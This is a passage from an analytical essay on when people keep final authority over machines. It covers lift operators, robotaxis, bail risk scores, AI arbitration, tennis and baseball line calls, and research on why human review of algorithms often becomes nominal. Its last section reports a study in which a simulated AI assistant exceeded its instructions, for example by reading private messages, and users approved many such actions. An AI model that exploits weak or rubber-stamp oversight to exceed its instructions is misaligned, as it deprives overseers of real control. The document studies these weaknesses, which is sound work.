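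In a busy office building, lift operators brought the car level with the floor, closed the doors on a crowd without hurting anyone, and followed the directions of a "starter" in the lobby, who decided when each car should leave. To replace them, manufacturers had to automate all of this, including the coordination of several lifts. Otis installed an early system that did so in a Dallas office building in 1950. For large buildings, most of the fifty-year wait was therefore the time it took to develop machines that could do the work.

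The evidence that the public feared automatic lifts is weaker than the story implies. Manufacturers advertised the lifts' safety and fitted them with telephones and alarm buttons to reassure passengers, but people in small apartment buildings had been riding alone for decades. Fear may have slowed adoption in offices, but it may not have been the main obstacle.

The strike's effect is also hard to judge, because suitable equipment arrived within about five years of it. The strike gave landlords a reason to buy the new lifts, but so did the saving on operators' wages. Most large buildings had switched by about 1970. The economist James Bessen found that, of roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the lift operator was the only one that automation had largely eliminated by 2010.

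### Taxis without drivers

Companies first tested self-driving cars with a safety driver, an employee whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed. This arrangement, known as a human on the loop, was not reliably safe. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software kept misclassifying her, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

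California removed the safety driver in stages. Its motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Arizona had no comparable sequence of permits, and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

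The state could also take permission away. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later closed the service.

Waymo kept growing, and by 1 September 2026 it was running driverless taxis in 13 American metropolitan areas (Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service area in five places within a week (Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California state data show 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Growth has not been smooth, as Waymo stopped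 using freeways for more than two months earlier in the year.

Waymo's remote staff still assisted its driverless taxis about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter. A car sends them a request for advice when its software can't interpret a situation, so they resolve some unusual cases but don't approve ordinary driving decisions.

The best comparison with human drivers is a 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, which covered 56.7 million driverless miles. It found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the cars had driven only in cities the company had chosen, mostly with good weather. But the crash reports they used are public, and the difference is too large for these limitations to explain easily.

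Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the same statistics as in the cockpit example to calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they matched human drivers. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it could cover the distance in about two years. But the 275 million figure assumes no fatal crashes, and a few have already involved Waymo cars, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

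### Heavy trucks and the remaining bans

New York State has resisted driverless taxis longer than any other big American market. Its law requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and its test permits require a person in the driving seat. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal that would have allowed driverless taxis outside New York City.

Driverless trucks have met more resistance than driverless taxis because trucks are heavier and travel faster, and trucking employs far more drivers. California long kept driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds off its roads, even for testing, though by 2025 regulators had drafted rules to let companies apply for permits. The state's legislature voted in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person aboard such trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, arguing in 2023 that the regulators already had enough power. A law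 requiring a person aboard would have been much harder to undo than a regulator's refusal to issue permits.

Texas allowed trucks to run without a driver, and in May 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driving seat, though an observer rode in the back on some trips. Within weeks, Aurora moved the observer to the driving seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, but said the observer was not necessary for safety. Because the state did not require a person at the wheel, this protection depended on the supplier. Like Anthropic's contract terms, it would last only until the customer found another supplier.

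### How long people stayed

One way to measure these delays is to count from the first comparable service that ran without the person:

| Case | First done elsewhere | Done here | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis in San Francisco | 2020 (Phoenix) | 2023 | 3 years |
| Lifts in large offices | 1950 (Dallas) | Mostly by about 1970 | About 20 years |
| Paris line 1 | 1983 (Lille) | 2012 | 29 years |
| Victoria line | 1983 (Lille) | Not yet | 43 years so far |
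| American freight trains | 2018 (Western Australia) | Not yet | 8 years so far |

These gaps overstate how long people kept a job that a machine could have done in the same place. Lille's trains have never had to run through the Victoria line's tunnels, and running trains on an empty desert railway does little to show whether a freight train could pass through Chicago without a driver.

London's delay in automating the Victoria line, the longest gap, comes from cost. No law appears to require a driver there, and TfL would consider converting the line if it made financial sense. This case therefore gives little reason to expect a person to stay once the cost falls. Wages help to explain why taxis changed so much faster. A Tube driver's pay is spread over hundreds of passengers, while a taxi driver's pay comes from one fare at a time, so removing the taxi driver saves far more per passenger.

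Permits delayed driverless taxis by a few years at most, and may even have helped by letting regulators make a series of small decisions instead of one large one. New York's ban has kept driverless taxis out so far, even though they now have a strong safety record elsewhere. The ban is therefore a better counterexample to the coupling claim than the Victoria line, but a recent one. The American crew rule is even more recent, and railways can avoid it by proving that a one-person crew is as safe as a two-person crew.

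## Judges and umpires

Many people would want a person to judge them even if a machine would be more accurate, whereas most passengers don't mind who drives a train as long as it arrives. A limit on machines' authority that rests on this preference should not weaken as machines improve, so courts and sport could supply lasting examples of people keeping the final decision, which transport mostly did not. Sport is easier to test than the courts because a camera can show whether a ball was out, but nothing can show whether a prison sentence was right.

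### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether that person will return to court and stay out of trouble. Many American courts give the judge a *risk score*, calculated with a formula researchers derived from the records of earlier defendants. The Public Safety Assessment, which is widely used, uses nine facts about the defendant's age, charges and record. For the risk of missing a hearing, it adds one point for another pending charge, one for a past conviction, one for a missed hearing more than two years ago, and either two for one more recent missed hearing or four for more than one. A defendant with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed hearing gets four points out of seven, which converts to 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation, such as cash bail, but the judge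 may ignore the recommendation.

Some states also use scores in sentencing. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car used in a shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a formula he wasn't allowed to see.

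In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores but not to treat them as decisive. The judge must give other reasons that would support the sentence by themselves. Reports containing a score must also warn that the formula is secret, that it draws on data about groups, and that some studies suggest it overrates the risk from minority offenders. These rules formally leave the decision with the judge, but they are hard to enforce because a judge swayed by a score can usually find other reasons in the file. Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score.

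A trial in Dane County, also in Wisconsin, tested how seeing a score affects judges' bail decisions. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the court received the Public Safety Assessment. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that decisions differed from its recommendation in roughly 25% of cases with the score and about 30% without it. The score did not make the decisions more accurate. Always following its recommendation would have made them worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it.

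Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reached almost the opposite conclusion about bail in a large American city. When judges there overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. The two studies covered different places, judges and scores, and both had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges clearly change outcomes, but it is uncertain whether the algorithm predicts better than they do. A sentencing judge must also decide how much punishment a crime deserves, and there is no record of correct answers for testing either the judge or an algorithm.

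### Laws that reserve judgement for people

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that assesses a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality, and a version of the rule is still in force. Nobody had a machine that could judge people in 1978, so this rule, like the American prescribing rule, did not come from comparing machines with human judges.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, applies to many decisions made outside courts. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. (A separate directive sets a similar rule for criminal courts.) Organisations can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If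 they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the result.

Under European regulators' guidance, a company can't avoid Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by paying a clerk to approve everything the machine produces. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Article 22 is therefore one of the few limits on automation meant to prevent human control in name only, although its exceptions still allow much automation.

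In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that sets the most explicit limit on AI's role. The opinion allows AI to assist judges but forbids it to decide cases in their place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI output only for reference and remain responsible for the ruling. The court could replace the opinion, but better technology alone would not be a reason to do so.

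Chinese practice may give the machine more influence than the opinion suggests. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. If the report is accurate, a busy judge could avoid extra work by accepting the recommendation. Wisconsin, by contrast, requires a judge who agrees with the score to give independent reasons.

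### Choosing an AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator settle it instead of a court. Since they can choose who judges them, they might in principle choose a machine. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR) began offering an "AI arbitrator". Sinnott, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that it handles two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone, and that both parties must opt in.

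National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes an arbitration procedure that uses AI. Both sides submit their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises the case. The parties check the summary and comment on it. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, then confirms the structure for the legal analysis. The AI writes the analysis and a draft award, which the human revises if necessary and signs. The AI learned from more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

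So the AI can propose an outcome but cannot impose one, even if both parties would be happy to proceed without a human arbitrator. The arrangement is less of an exception than its name implies, though how much less depends largely on how often arbitrators change the drafts. AAA-ICDR does not appear to have published that figure, or any results from decided cases. Its early tests suggested savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. *International Arbitration*, from the law firm Akin, gives a more optimistic projection of 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would save 40–50% of the time. All of these figures come from the organisation selling the service.

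A losing party might argue that the human arbitrator improperly delegated the decision to AI. Omer Er, a lawyer interviewed in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, thinks the human must actively edit the draft, not merely endorse it. A Canadian decision has already set aside an arbitral award for relying too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect this reliance if the award contained no obvious mistakes, such as invented cases.

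The pressure to delegate more will probably grow. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) finds that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't, though they may have started using it because they already trusted it. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports plans to extend the service to other kinds of dispute, but for now AAA-ICDR considers it unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complicated facts.

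### Line calls in tennis

Professional tennis gave the decision to machines in two steps. From 2006, big tournaments let players appeal a line judge's call to Hawk-Eye, which uses several cameras to calculate where the ball landed. Later, the same kind of system began calling every ball. According to The London Economic, the 2020 US Open, held during the pandemic, was the first Grand Slam tournament to rely on it fully.

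Wimbledon changed more slowly because of its attachment to tradition. It tested electronic line calling in 2024 and used it on every court from 2025, which ended 147 years of human line calls and eliminated 300 jobs at each tournament. Front Office Sports' *Wimbledon to Replace Line Judges With Electronic Line Calling* reports that players had come to prefer electronic calling.

The chair umpire stayed but proved a weak backup. During a match on Centre Court in July 2025, staff switched off part of the line-calling system by mistake, and it missed three calls in one game. Television footage showed one of the balls was out, but the umpire had the point replayed. The club then prevented operators from switching the system off during a match, but did not bring back the line judges.

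The French Open still used line judges in 2026, probably more because of national pride and custom than because of its clay surface. Defenders of the practice point out that the ball leaves a mark on clay that an umpire can inspect, but the men's tour uses electronic calls at its own clay tournaments.

### Balls and strikes in baseball

If a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike or a ball, depending on whether it passed through the *strike zone*, an area above the plate. Hawk-Eye can measure this as well as it measures tennis shots. But in September 2025, Major League Baseball (MLB) chose a challenge system for the 2026 season, much like the one Wimbledon had abandoned. The umpire makes every call, and only the batter, pitcher or catcher can appeal to the machine. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those it wins (MLB, 2025).

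MLB first tried full automation in the minor leagues. Early in the 2024 season of Triple-A, the level just below the majors, the machine called every pitch in the first three games of each series. Umpires made the calls in the last three, subject to challenges. The league switched entirely to challenges in June, according to ABC News' *MLB will test robot umpires at 13 spring training ballparks*. Players had used both systems within days of each other, so their opinions are unusually well informed.

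In a 2023 league survey, only 16% of Triple-A players and coaches preferred full automation of ball and strike calls. In a later league poll of players and field staff, 8% preferred it, 54% preferred letting players challenge the umpire's calls, and 38% wanted umpires alone, according to Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025). Experience with the automatic strike zone does not seem to have increased support for full automation, whereas users of Anthropic's coding agent gave it more freedom as they gained experience.

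This surprised Rob Manfred, the league's commissioner, who says in the Los Angeles Times' *Robots calling balls and strikes in MLB?* (2024) that he had expected everyone to favour getting every call right. One of the players' reasons was *framing*, the catcher's skill of catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. Players regard it as part of the art of the game, according to TribLive, and it would be worthless against a machine.

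In the Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* (2026), 73% of MLB fans accepted human error by umpires. They opposed reviewing every pitch by 45% to 31%, although this might sound slower than having a machine make the calls.

Manfred said umpires were more receptive than players to automating every pitch, because a challenge shows a full stadium that the umpire was wrong (Ibarra (2025), in *Rob Manfred*). This is his account, not theirs, but if he is right, umpires were less keen than players to keep the umpires' authority. Professional self-interest, which helped to protect doctors, would then explain little about why the league preserved that authority.

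In the first season, players challenged 10,557 calls, or 4.35 a game, and the machine overturned 54% of them, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. That corrects two or three calls a game. If about 6% of an umpire's roughly 160 ball-or-strike calls in a game are wrong, as independent trackers have usually found, about seven mistakes still stand. The league could use the machine to correct nearly all of these but chooses not to.

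For calls that nobody challenges, baseball passes all three tests of a counterexample. The machine is more accurate, the umpire decides, and the decision affects the game. Cameras have tracked pitches in every major-league park since 2008, so umpires probably kept full authority for years after a machine could have done better. The machine's role grew in 2026, when its call became final on any pitch that a player validly challenges. It may grow again, as MLB tested machine appeals on checked swings, in which the batter starts to swing and stops, in one Triple-A league this year (KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?*).

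Preferences explain only part of the difference between the two sports. Wimbledon saved the pay for 300 jobs, but full automation would save baseball almost nothing because it would still need an umpire behind the plate for other decisions. Baseball catchers can also build careers on framing, which means making a ball look like a strike, and tennis has no equivalent skill. Still, the players' preferences can explain why baseball leaves known errors uncorrected, which cost and capability cannot.

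### The argument from legitimacy

John Roberts, now Chief Justice of the United States, told senators in 2005 that judges are like umpires and that his job would be to call balls and strikes. In his 2023 report on the federal courts, he used tennis to explain why machines should not replace judges. A ball either touched the line or didn't, he wrote, whereas legal decisions often involve grey areas that require human judgement.

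Defenders of human judges also argue that a court's authority depends on more than correct results. They say that people who lose a case are owed reasons they can understand and contest, and that someone must be accountable for the decision. A higher court can reverse a judge's ruling, and voters or legislators can sometimes remove a judge. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) add that in a democracy, people who judge others should also be liable to be judged. Unlike a human judge, a program could not stand trial under the laws it applies.

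Better technology or new laws could meet some of these demands. A program might give clearer reasons than many judges do, and a legislature could make an official responsible for the program's errors. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is harder to answer, because a program would not be a fellow citizen however accurate it became. That makes it the best basis for a permanent cap, though it will not persuade anyone who cares only about the result.

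The opposing view is that error and bias are unjust too, and that wrongly jailing someone does the same harm when the judge is human. Human judges can be very inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami succeeded in 5% of cases before one judge and 88% before another. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed in 2019 that courts should be willing to let a program judge if expert readers who don't know the author find its legal opinions as persuasive as those of good judges. Victor Yu and colleagues had tested MYCIN's treatment plans in much the same way forty years earlier.

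Replacing the judge would not remove the problem of bias, however. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risks about twice as often as white defendants, among people who did not reoffend. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that a program flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and that 60% of those it flags do so:

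| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 240 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 160 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 200/500 = 40% | 160/600 = 27% |

Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to reoffend, yet someone in group A who would not reoffend is much more likely to be flagged. If the groups' reoffending rates differ, only a perfect predictor could equalise all of these measures. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and it should be somebody who answers to the public. But a legislature could make that choice once, so this does not mean a person must decide each case.

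How long these caps last may depend on why people want a human judge. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) asked Americans to rate the fairness of imagined legal proceedings. People rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. The preference seemed to come largely from a belief that a human would be more accurate and thorough. If that is typical, much of the public's attachment to human judges rests on a belief about capability, and it could fade as machines improve. Baseball players kept their umpires after seeing the machine get the calls right, but they valued a skill that depends on umpires' mistakes. Few defendants have a similar reason to prefer a fallible judge.

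## What kept the caps in place

Nine conditions recur in these cases as possible reasons for keeping a person in charge. In the table, ● means the condition held, ◐ that it held in part, ○ that it did not hold, and ? that there is too little evidence to judge. "Burden of proof" means whoever wanted to remove the person had to prove the case for doing so. "Cheap person" means the person cost little compared with what was at stake. Where a cap moved or fell, the marks describe conditions while people were deciding whether to change it.

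| Case | Gatekeeper | Burden of proof | Liable person | Grave, visible errors | Little gained by speed | Cheap person | Organised profession | Public belief | No rival gains | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | ○ | ◐ | ◐ | ● | ◐ | ● | ○ | ● | ● | Lasted |
| Second pilot | ● | ● | ◐ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ? | ● | Lasted |
| Sedation | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ◐ | ● | ? | ● | Lasted |
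| Reading scans | ● | ● | ● | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | ● | ? | ◐ | Lasted |
| Victoria line | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ● | ● | ◐ | ● | ? | ● | Lasted |
| US freight, second crew member | ● | ● | ◐ | ● | ● | ◐ | ● | ? | ◐ | Lasted |
| Courts | ◐ | ● | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ● | ● | ● | ● | Lasted |
| Baseball, unchallenged pitches | ● | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | Lasted |
| Air defence | ○ | ○ | ◐ | ● | ○ | ● | ○ | ? | ○ | Moved |
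| Prescription renewals, Utah | ● | ○ | ● | ○ | ◐ | ○ | ● | ? | ○ | Moved |
| Insulin doses | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ◐ | Moved |
| Flight engineer | ● | ○ | ◐ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ? | ○ | Fell |
| Retinal exams | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ? | ◐ | Fell |
| Paris line 1 | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ● | ● | ◐ | ● | ? | ● | Fell |
| Lifts | ? | ○ | ○ | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | ● | ◐ | ○ | Fell |
| Taxis, California | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ◐ | ? | ○ | Fell |
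| Tennis line calls | ● | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ● | ○ | ? | ○ | ◐ | Fell |

Many of these marks are debatable. For example, nuclear launch has only half a mark for liability because a president answers to voters rather than to a court. "Lasted" means only that the person is still there, and in several rows that is partly because of capability lag.

### Necessary conditions and mere delays

A condition isn't necessary if a cap lasted without it. The cap on nuclear launch lasted without a gatekeeper or an organised profession, and the one in baseball lasted although umpires aren't liable for bad calls. The cap in radiology has lasted even though radiologists are expensive, but it might be less secure if the software were better. Four conditions held at least partly for every lasting cap: the burden of proof, grave and visible errors, little to gain from speed, and no rival who gains by delegating. Public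 belief may be a fifth, but there is evidence about it for only three of the eight.

None of the four is enough alone to keep a cap in place, and several together can still fail. California's taxis met the first five conditions in the table, yet they lost their drivers three years after Phoenix's taxis did. They lacked two other conditions, since drivers were expensive and the companies had competitors.

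The column on rivals separates the two groups best. Someone clearly gained by delegating in five of the nine cases where the cap gave way, and in none of the eight where it lasted. If rivals had nothing to do with the outcome, the chance of all five falling among those nine would be 126/6,188, or about 2%. But the table has nine columns, and if they were independent and each had the same 2% chance, at least one would show such a pattern about 17% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because anyone filling in the table already knows how each case ended.

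The caps may also help create the conditions that seem to explain them. No regulator lets airlines fly with one pilot, so the cap itself helps protect each airline from rivals that would gain by doing so. Nine yes-or-no conditions can also combine in 512 ways, and seventeen cases can cover at most seventeen of them. The table can rule out some simple explanations, such as danger alone, but it can't establish a law.

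The other conditions look more like delays. A union contract kept a third person in the cockpit of United's 737s for more than a decade, but then the job disappeared. California's permits added a delay of a few years. Liability did little to keep the final decision with people once the maker of the retinal test agreed to cover the test's errors.

### What the matched pairs isolate

The flight engineer and the second pilot are the closest comparison, because they involve the same aircraft, regulator and unions. They differ in two ways. Airlines with two-pilot jets already had lower costs than those that carried an engineer, and the 1981 task force asked for proof that the engineer was needed. Nobody now flies airliners with one pilot, and regulators ask for proof that the second pilot is *not* needed. The two-pilot jets had provided the evidence that made it reasonable to put the burden of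 proof on those who wanted to keep the engineer.

American freight railways show more clearly how the burden of proof affects the outcome. The federal regulator had no accident data showing that one-person crews were less safe, either when it dropped its proposed crew-size rule in 2019 or when it imposed one in 2024. The burden of proof shifted from one side to the other between those decisions, probably because the administration changed.

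Nuclear launch and air defence differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what kept the caps in place. The need for speed is the obvious explanation, but it fits some cases poorly. Launch on warning leaves a president only minutes, and the president still decides. Attack drones rarely need faster reactions than a pilot's, yet they are starting to fly the last few hundred metres without one. Both cases are better explained by whether delegating first brings an immediate advantage, or by whether anyone could recover from a mistake, but these two cases can't show which explanation is right.

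The Victoria line and Paris line 1 have the same marks on all nine conditions but opposite outcomes, so the conditions don't explain the difference. It came mostly from the tunnels, the platforms and the cost of changing them, and a limit of that kind ends once someone pays for the changes.

It may be too early to treat the contrast between tennis and baseball as evidence of how strongly players' preferences influence the outcome. Tennis also began with challenges, in 2006. The 2020 US Open still had line judges on its two main courts, and the first Grand Slam without any was the 2021 Australian Open, 15 years after challenges began. On the same timetable, baseball, which began challenges in 2026, would reach that stage in 2041.

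Challenges also changed how tennis officials made the calls that nobody challenged. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' first calls in 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them, using Hawk-Eye's measurements as the truth. Once players could challenge, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often for balls up to 20 mm out, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 percentage points less often for balls up to 20 mm in. This is probably because a wrong "out" call stops the rally, so if it is reversed, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which starts arguments. There was no sign that officials became careless because the machine would catch their mistakes, but they made different mistakes, so the machine influenced decisions that were formally still theirs. The paper also cites early evidence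 of similar shifts among baseball umpires in 2026.

### When a firm keeps the person

A simple model explains why cost and liability matter, and why a law works differently from either. Suppose a person's involvement costs a firm *w* per decision and reduces the chance of a disaster by Δ*p*. The disaster causes a loss *L*, and the firm must bear a share *s* of it. A firm that cares only about money keeps the person while

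*s* × Δ*p* × *L* > *w*.

Suppose a reviewer costs $5 per decision and a disaster costs $1 million. The machine alone would cause a disaster once in 50,000 decisions, and the reviewer prevents half of these disasters, so Δ*p* is 1 in 100,000.

| Situation | Δ*p* | *s* | Value of the reviewer to the firm | Choice at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $10.00 | Keep |
| Machine errs a quarter as often | 1 in 400,000 | 1 | $2.50 | Remove |
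| Firm bears a quarter of the loss | 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | $2.50 | Remove |
| Both | 1 in 400,000 | 0.25 | $0.63 | Remove |

In the second row, the firm's choice is right for both the firm and society, because the reviewer now costs more than the harm he prevents. In the third row, the reviewer still prevents $10 of harm for $5, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Contract terms can make *s* very small. If a court enforced a $200 cap on damages for a $1 million injury, *s* would be 1 in 5,000.

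Better machines can reduce Δ*p* in a second way, because the person may pay less attention. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the better AI, an effect known as "falling asleep at the wheel". If the reviewer in the example caught only a quarter of the improved machine's errors, his value would fall from $2.50 to $1.25.

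For some tasks Δ*p* may be negative. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A firm with such a model would save money by removing the doctor, even if the doctor worked for free. However, written cases leave out much of what doctors do.

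No law required a person to approve the commands of Anthropic's coding agent, and the case for having one weakened when an automatic check caught far more. In the company's test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Only 6 of the commands that testers refused would have passed the check, so adding a person to it would have stopped just 0.6% more of the dangerous commands. The company then made the automatic check the default. It was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, but the gap between the testers and the check is very large.

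Under a legal cap, the firm must employ the reviewer whether Δ*p* is 1 in 100,000 or zero, and whatever share of the loss it bears. Suppose a second pilot costs an airline $1,000 a flight and a crash costs $1 billion. If an aircraft with one pilot met the target of one accident in ten million flights, a second pilot could prevent at most $100 of expected loss per flight. The airline would want to drop the second pilot at roughly the time the machine became good enough to meet that target, and only the rule would stop it.

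The sum still determines how hard firms push against the rule. In the second row, a legal cap costs the firm $2.50 per decision, or $25 million a year at ten million decisions, which is enough to justify heavy lobbying. A cap can outlast the economic case for it, but the pressure to repeal it grows as the machine improves.

Firms also have a cheaper option than repeal, which is to shorten the review. A law can require a person to approve each decision without ensuring that the person thinks about it. If five minutes of a reviewer's attention costs $5, fifteen seconds costs 25 cents. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal in this way once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle.

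### Whether people really decided

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can avoid the restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a clerk who approves everything. Preserving officials' discretion depends on people knowing when to overrule an algorithm, but in most studies they followed bad advice and rejected good advice. None of the policies that require "meaningful" involvement defines the term. The measures those policies suggest, such as explaining the algorithm's output, often made people trust the algorithm more even when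 it was wrong.

Green also sees a contradiction in the whole approach. Agencies buy algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' errors. He finds the same contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling. A risk score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one if it may only support a sentence the judge would have passed anyway.

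Green also charges that human oversight protects the institution. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. That would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to bring in the machine, one of the four conditions shared by all the lasting caps.

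Much of the research behind his review used older algorithms, but recent experiments with language models have had similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from a chatbot. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%, while those whose advice had no planted errors scored 84.9%.

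Experience only partly protects people against a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

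Reviewers can improve the average result and still be poor at stopping the machine's errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's answers led doctors to correct 110 mistakes and to abandon 23 right answers. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. Doctors did so in 23 of the 25 cases where no cited source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that a machine can be harder to overrule when it shows its evidence.

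People can also let unauthorised actions through when they approve each action separately. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave people from outside the software industry a simulated AI assistant that sometimes went beyond its instructions, for instance by reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve each action allowed 40% of the unauthorised ones. They may have wanted some of these, since almost everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but the figure is still 32% without that action.

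Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of presenting an AI agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

Other results are more encouraging. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so they made this switch in one in ten of the readings where it was wrong. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists usually caught the model's fabrications, and that cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall.

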